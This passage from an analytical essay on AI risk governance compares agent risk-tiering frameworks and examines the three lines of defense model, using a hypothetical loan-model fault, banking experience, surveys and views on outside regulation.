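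It then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, without multiplying them. The company sets a minimum for each, and risks that reach both need specific controls. A hypothetical agent that researches topics online has 38 applicable risks. Ten of them reach the minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. A second hypothetical agent, which builds web apps, has 48 applicable risks, and 25 reach its minimums. Part of that difference arises because the company chose a lower likelihood minimum for the second agent, so the counts don't measure how much more dangerous it is.

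The double threshold makes no exception for the most severe risks. Under the research agent's settings, a risk with the worst possible impact but a likelihood of 3 would drop off the list unless the framework's mandatory basic controls covered it.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) take a stricter approach in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. A company scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether people can reverse its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high tier. High-tier controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may include board approval. Medium-tier agents need measures such as a kill switch, and low-tier agents need documentation, logs and basic human oversight.

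Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. In one illustration, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because it handles regulated data and scores 3 for data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score to separate low from medium risk, but it never changes the result, because under their rules an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1.

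This strictness could defeat the purpose of tiering. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent, rating four as high risk and three as medium. Even an assistant that answers questions from internal documents isn't rated low. If all of a company's agents need enhanced controls, tiering saves little of the effort that Rao wanted to redirect.

TrustX also leaves out half of Rao's harm assessment. Its "blast radius" dimension measures how widely harm could spread, but no dimension measures how badly a failure would hurt each person. Only a separate checklist covers whether an agent makes credit decisions, and it influences the recommended controls but not the tier.

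The scores also don't always follow the rubric. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions should get a 3 for action authority, but Liu and colleagues give a 1 to a typical transaction agent, which they describe as executing purchases and payments. Changing that score to 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk.

Both papers illustrate their frameworks, but neither tests whether the ratings predict harm. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative, acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and recommend a new assessment when an agent gains new integrations or access to more data. A simple first test of either framework would be to have several teams in a company rate the same ten agents separately. If the teams disagreed about which agents could do serious harm, the company would need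 clearer definitions before using the ratings to decide who may approve a launch.

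## Who checks whom under the three lines of defense, and is that enough?

A strict risk rating achieves little unless someone outside the project does the extra checks. Rao divides that work using the three lines of defense, which he described to Fiddler AI as a simple but effective way to get started.

In Rao's version, the first line is the data scientists and engineers who build the model. They need to understand what they are building and watch for risk. The second line is a compliance group that works close to the engineers but is independent of them. It measures accuracy, examines the training data and tests the model on a holdout sample of past cases that the builders kept out of training. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether controls work. Rao wants it to examine the whole process, from development to monitoring.

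This is clear about who looks at what, but it doesn't settle who can stop a release or how bad news reaches the board.

### One fault in a loan model

Suppose a lender's records leave the salary field blank for self-employed people, and its new model treats a blank as zero. The builders check overall accuracy and notice nothing wrong.

The compliance group then runs the model on 10,000 past loans that borrowers repaid. The model would have refused 1,022 of them, or about 10%, which is within the lender's limit. But one tester splits the results by type of work. The model would have refused 752 of the 9,400 employees (8%) and 270 of the 600 self-employed borrowers (45%). There are too few self-employed borrowers for their refusals to stand out in the total.

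The second line finds the fault, but the lender's own rules determine whether it can stop the release, because Rao's guide leaves the decision on a failed test to the business sponsor or product owner. A safer rule would let the head of the compliance group hold the release until the model passes, and let only the company's oversight body overrule that decision. The builders should repair the model, since testers who rewrote it would be checking their own work next time.

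The board can hear about the fault from senior managers, who learn of it from the head of compliance and pass on serious problems, or directly from internal audit. An auditor would ask why the builders missed the blanks, whether other models use the same records, and whether the release was really held back. If the sponsor launched the model anyway, the board would learn of it from someone who doesn't work for the sponsor.

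If the tester had looked only at the total, the lender would have started rejecting nearly half of its creditworthy self-employed applicants. Internal audit might not have examined the model until months later.

### The Institute of Internal Auditors' two models

The best-known version of the scheme is in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body. Its first line is operational managers, who own the risks and must correct any failings. At a lender, these would include the head of home loans, whom Rao's list of data scientists and engineers leaves out. Including such managers is a useful correction, because engineers can repair a model but usually can't decide to stop lending with it.

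The IIA revised the model in July 2020 and dropped "defense" from its name. IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defending against losses. The IIA updated the text again in September 2024, and the main differences from 2013 are these:

| | 2013 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| What a line is | A separate, clearly identified function | A role, not a department |
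| Combining lines | Only in exceptional situations, especially at small organizations | First- and second-line roles may blend, while internal audit stays independent |
| Second line's independence | Limited; it reports mainly to management | Never complete, though it may report directly to the board |
| The board | The lines serve it, along with senior management | It has its own listed duties, including oversight of internal audit |

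Rao's separate compliance group fits the 2013 model. Under the 2020 model, a small lender could instead have two data scientists test each other's work. That costs less, but each has a reason to be lenient because the other will soon be testing their model.

According to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk management and internal audit*, a parliamentary commission on British banking concluded in 2013 that the three lines had failed partly because the boundaries between them were blurred. Staff who brought in revenue also had higher status than the people checking them. The commission wanted separate lines with distinct authority, whereas the IIA's revision gives companies more freedom to combine the first two.

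The IIA is stricter about internal audit. If auditors have recently been responsible for an activity, the board needs independent assurance about it from a qualified third party.

### Who fills each line at an AI developer

Jonas Schuett, a researcher who applied the three lines to AI companies in 2023, called Rao and Golbin's 2021 article the most notable earlier work by practitioners. But he wrote that their proposal "only scratches the surface", since they gave the three lines just a short section. His criticism of the lack of detail is fair, but it doesn't mean their division of duties is wrong.

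According to Schuett, the first line starts with the senior researchers who lead individual projects at a research lab, or the managers of individual AI products at a large technology company. Responsibility then rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting that responsibility between two executives, because each would carry less of it.

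Schuett's second line consists mainly of the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team. Lawyers belong there only if they advise, because those responsible for making the company comply are part of the first line. He would generally not give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job.

For the third line, he says large technology companies should add AI specialists to their existing internal audit teams. Most research labs had no such team when he wrote, so they would need to create one or give at least one person the job. An ethics board could also take on third-line duties if it were independent of management.

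He argues that this arrangement could close gaps in risk coverage. A gap can appear when nobody is responsible for a risk, when two teams each assume the other is handling it, or when the responsible person lacks time or expertise. In the loan example, the builders might assume the data department checks for blanks, while the data department assumes the model handles them. Naming an owner for the check would prevent that, and an auditor could look for other checks without owners.

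Schuett concedes that he found no public data on how many AI incidents come from such gaps, and he calls this part of his case speculative. He also accepts that a company needs able and willing staff as well as a structure. He puts more weight on internal audit's ability to find practices that look good on paper but fail in use, provided the auditors are able and willing to look.

### Objections from experience in banking

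The first complaint is that the model is expensive. *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes banks that put risk controllers inside the first line and found the arrangement costly and top-heavy. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among those that revised their frameworks. Schuett replies that some duplication is worthwhile because it prevents gaps, and that a company should err toward too much coverage where risks are catastrophic. For a loan model, a second test is worth paying for mainly when it differs from the first, since repeating the builders' check of overall accuracy would not have exposed the blank salaries.

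More checkers can also make everyone less careful. Schuett cites a 2018 study of the model by Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, who sum up the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose builders, testers and auditors each miss one serious fault in five. A board that assumes their mistakes are unrelated would expect only one fault in 125 to get past all three. But if they all rely on the same records and look at the same totals, they may all miss the same faults, and one in five would still get through.

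The second line also depends on the people it checks. Zhivitskaya has pointed out that its staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, add that these staff can be too close to the people seeking profits and may lack the skill to challenge them. Rao's compliance group, which is supposed to be close to the engineers yet independent, is exposed to the same risks. Giving the group its own access to the data and code would help, as would keeping the business sponsor from setting its pay. The IIA holds that the second line can never be fully independent, so companies also need internal audit.

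But independent auditors may not understand the model. Schuett says AI-specific internal auditing is still at an early stage, and he suggests commissioning outside audits where needed. An auditor without technical training can check that a test took place and that the company waited for the result before release, but can't easily tell whether it was the right test.

Internal audit can also come too late. PwC's *Responsible AI and internal audit* (2025) recommends involving auditors in design and setting up a review before any high-risk model launches. This would catch some faults earlier, but it could compromise the auditors' independence. Under the IIA's rules, auditors may advise on a project but not make decisions for it. An auditor who approved the loan model's design could not then give the board an independent opinion of it.

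In *Three Lines of Defense*, Hoefer, Cooke and Curry (2020) think the focus on structure misses the main problem. They argue that informal norms and peer pressure determine whether employees speak up, and that companies now value ticking boxes over results. All three worked for or advised Starling, which sells software for predicting employees' behavior, and they recommend tools of that kind. They also know banking well, since Curry once headed the OCC and Cooke ran operational risk at HSBC. Their point about speaking up does apply to the tester who finds the 45% refusal rate and has to report it to a manager who has promised a launch date.

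### Evidence that it reduces harm

The three lines model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed the IIA's version. That figure leaves out anyone who didn't know the model, so it probably overstates adoption. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, adoption was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

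Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defense model reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within a company is better than comparing different companies, but the sample is small, and managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the actual risk hasn't fallen. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that is a poor measure of harm to customers.

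Past banking scandals are some evidence against the three lines model, though poor implementation might explain them. Schuett suggests that AI companies ask how to implement the model effectively rather than whether it is effective. This is sensible advice for a manager who has to organize the work somehow, but it also makes the model very hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any failure on how a company applied it.

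A lender could gather some evidence of its own by planting known faults in test copies of its models, without telling the people who check them, and counting how many each line finds.

### PwC's survey of 310 executives

PwC, which Rao had left by then, surveyed 310 US business leaders at director level or above between September 26 and October 2, 2025. Of these, 56% said first-line teams, which PwC lists as IT, engineering, data and AI, now lead responsible AI work (PwC, 2025).

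Respondents could choose only one function as having "primary responsibility for driving responsible AI and AI governance". Business units were a separate answer, even though the managers who run a business are part of the first line in the IIA's model. The 56% therefore describes technical teams more than everyone who owns the risk. PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that none of its respondents named business units as the main owner.

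In PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025), Jennifer Kosar, who leads the firm's US work on AI assurance, calls the 56% "a big change" from earlier committees. A single survey cannot measure a change, and Kosar gives no earlier figure. She also recommends the three lines of defense, which PwC helps companies set up.

The figure also doesn't show whether controls work. A company where engineers lead and a strong compliance group stops faulty releases would give PwC the same answer as one where engineers lead and nobody tests their work. The survey did ask how effective companies were at governance, but executives rated their own. Among those at what PwC calls the "strategic" stage, 78% said they were very effective at defining and communicating their priorities for responsible AI, compared with 35% at the "training" stage. Executives who believe their program is advanced are likely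 to rate its parts highly too.

A better survey would ask how many faults each line found before release, how many releases each stopped, and how many people complained afterward. Many companies would struggle to answer. A compliance group can't test a model it doesn't know about, and Kosar says only half of companies have effectively listed and tracked their uses of AI.

### Rules and inspectors from outside

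All three lines work for the company. In 2013 the IIA said that regulators and external auditors could act as additional lines, though they generally gather less extensive information about risk. Arndorfer and Minto proposed making them a formal fourth line for banks and insurers, but warned that poor communication among supervisors, internal auditors and external auditors could create new problems.

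Rao wants some outside control. Interviewed for Edwards's (2024) *Should Government Be Allowed to Regulate AI?*, he compared AI without government oversight to "a car hurtling down the road without brakes or a steering wheel". He accepted that governments can hold back where market incentives lead companies to regulate themselves, but thought they should step in when the risks are substantial and a few companies are competing for dominance. Two others in the article disagreed about the need for new rules. Arthur Maccabe of the University of Arizona argued that AI will always develop faster than comprehensive regulation, and the lawyer Rebecca Engrav said government should leave AI alone for now.

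Rao (2025) sounds more alarmed in his Fortune article, *I've been a thought leader on operationalizing AI for over 35 years*. He fears that the largest technology companies will win the AI race while doing catastrophic harm to society. Yet he concludes that the answer is "less about regulation and more about using AI responsibly", with some regulation at a pace the public accepts.

Rao takes air safety as his model. Experts learned from early accidents, and aviation gained mandatory licenses for pilots and technicians, certified repair stations and manufacturing standards. This example supports stronger regulation than Rao asks for, because an airline can't waive a pilot's license the way his guide lets a sponsor waive a failed test.

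Outside auditors can examine a company without any new law, but Schuett thinks they complement internal audit rather than replace it. They may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and an audit typically covers only one point in time. If a lender gave the same auditors access to its staff and models all year, they could learn the context and see changes as they happened. But auditors hired by the lender would still have no legal power to stop it from using a faulty model.
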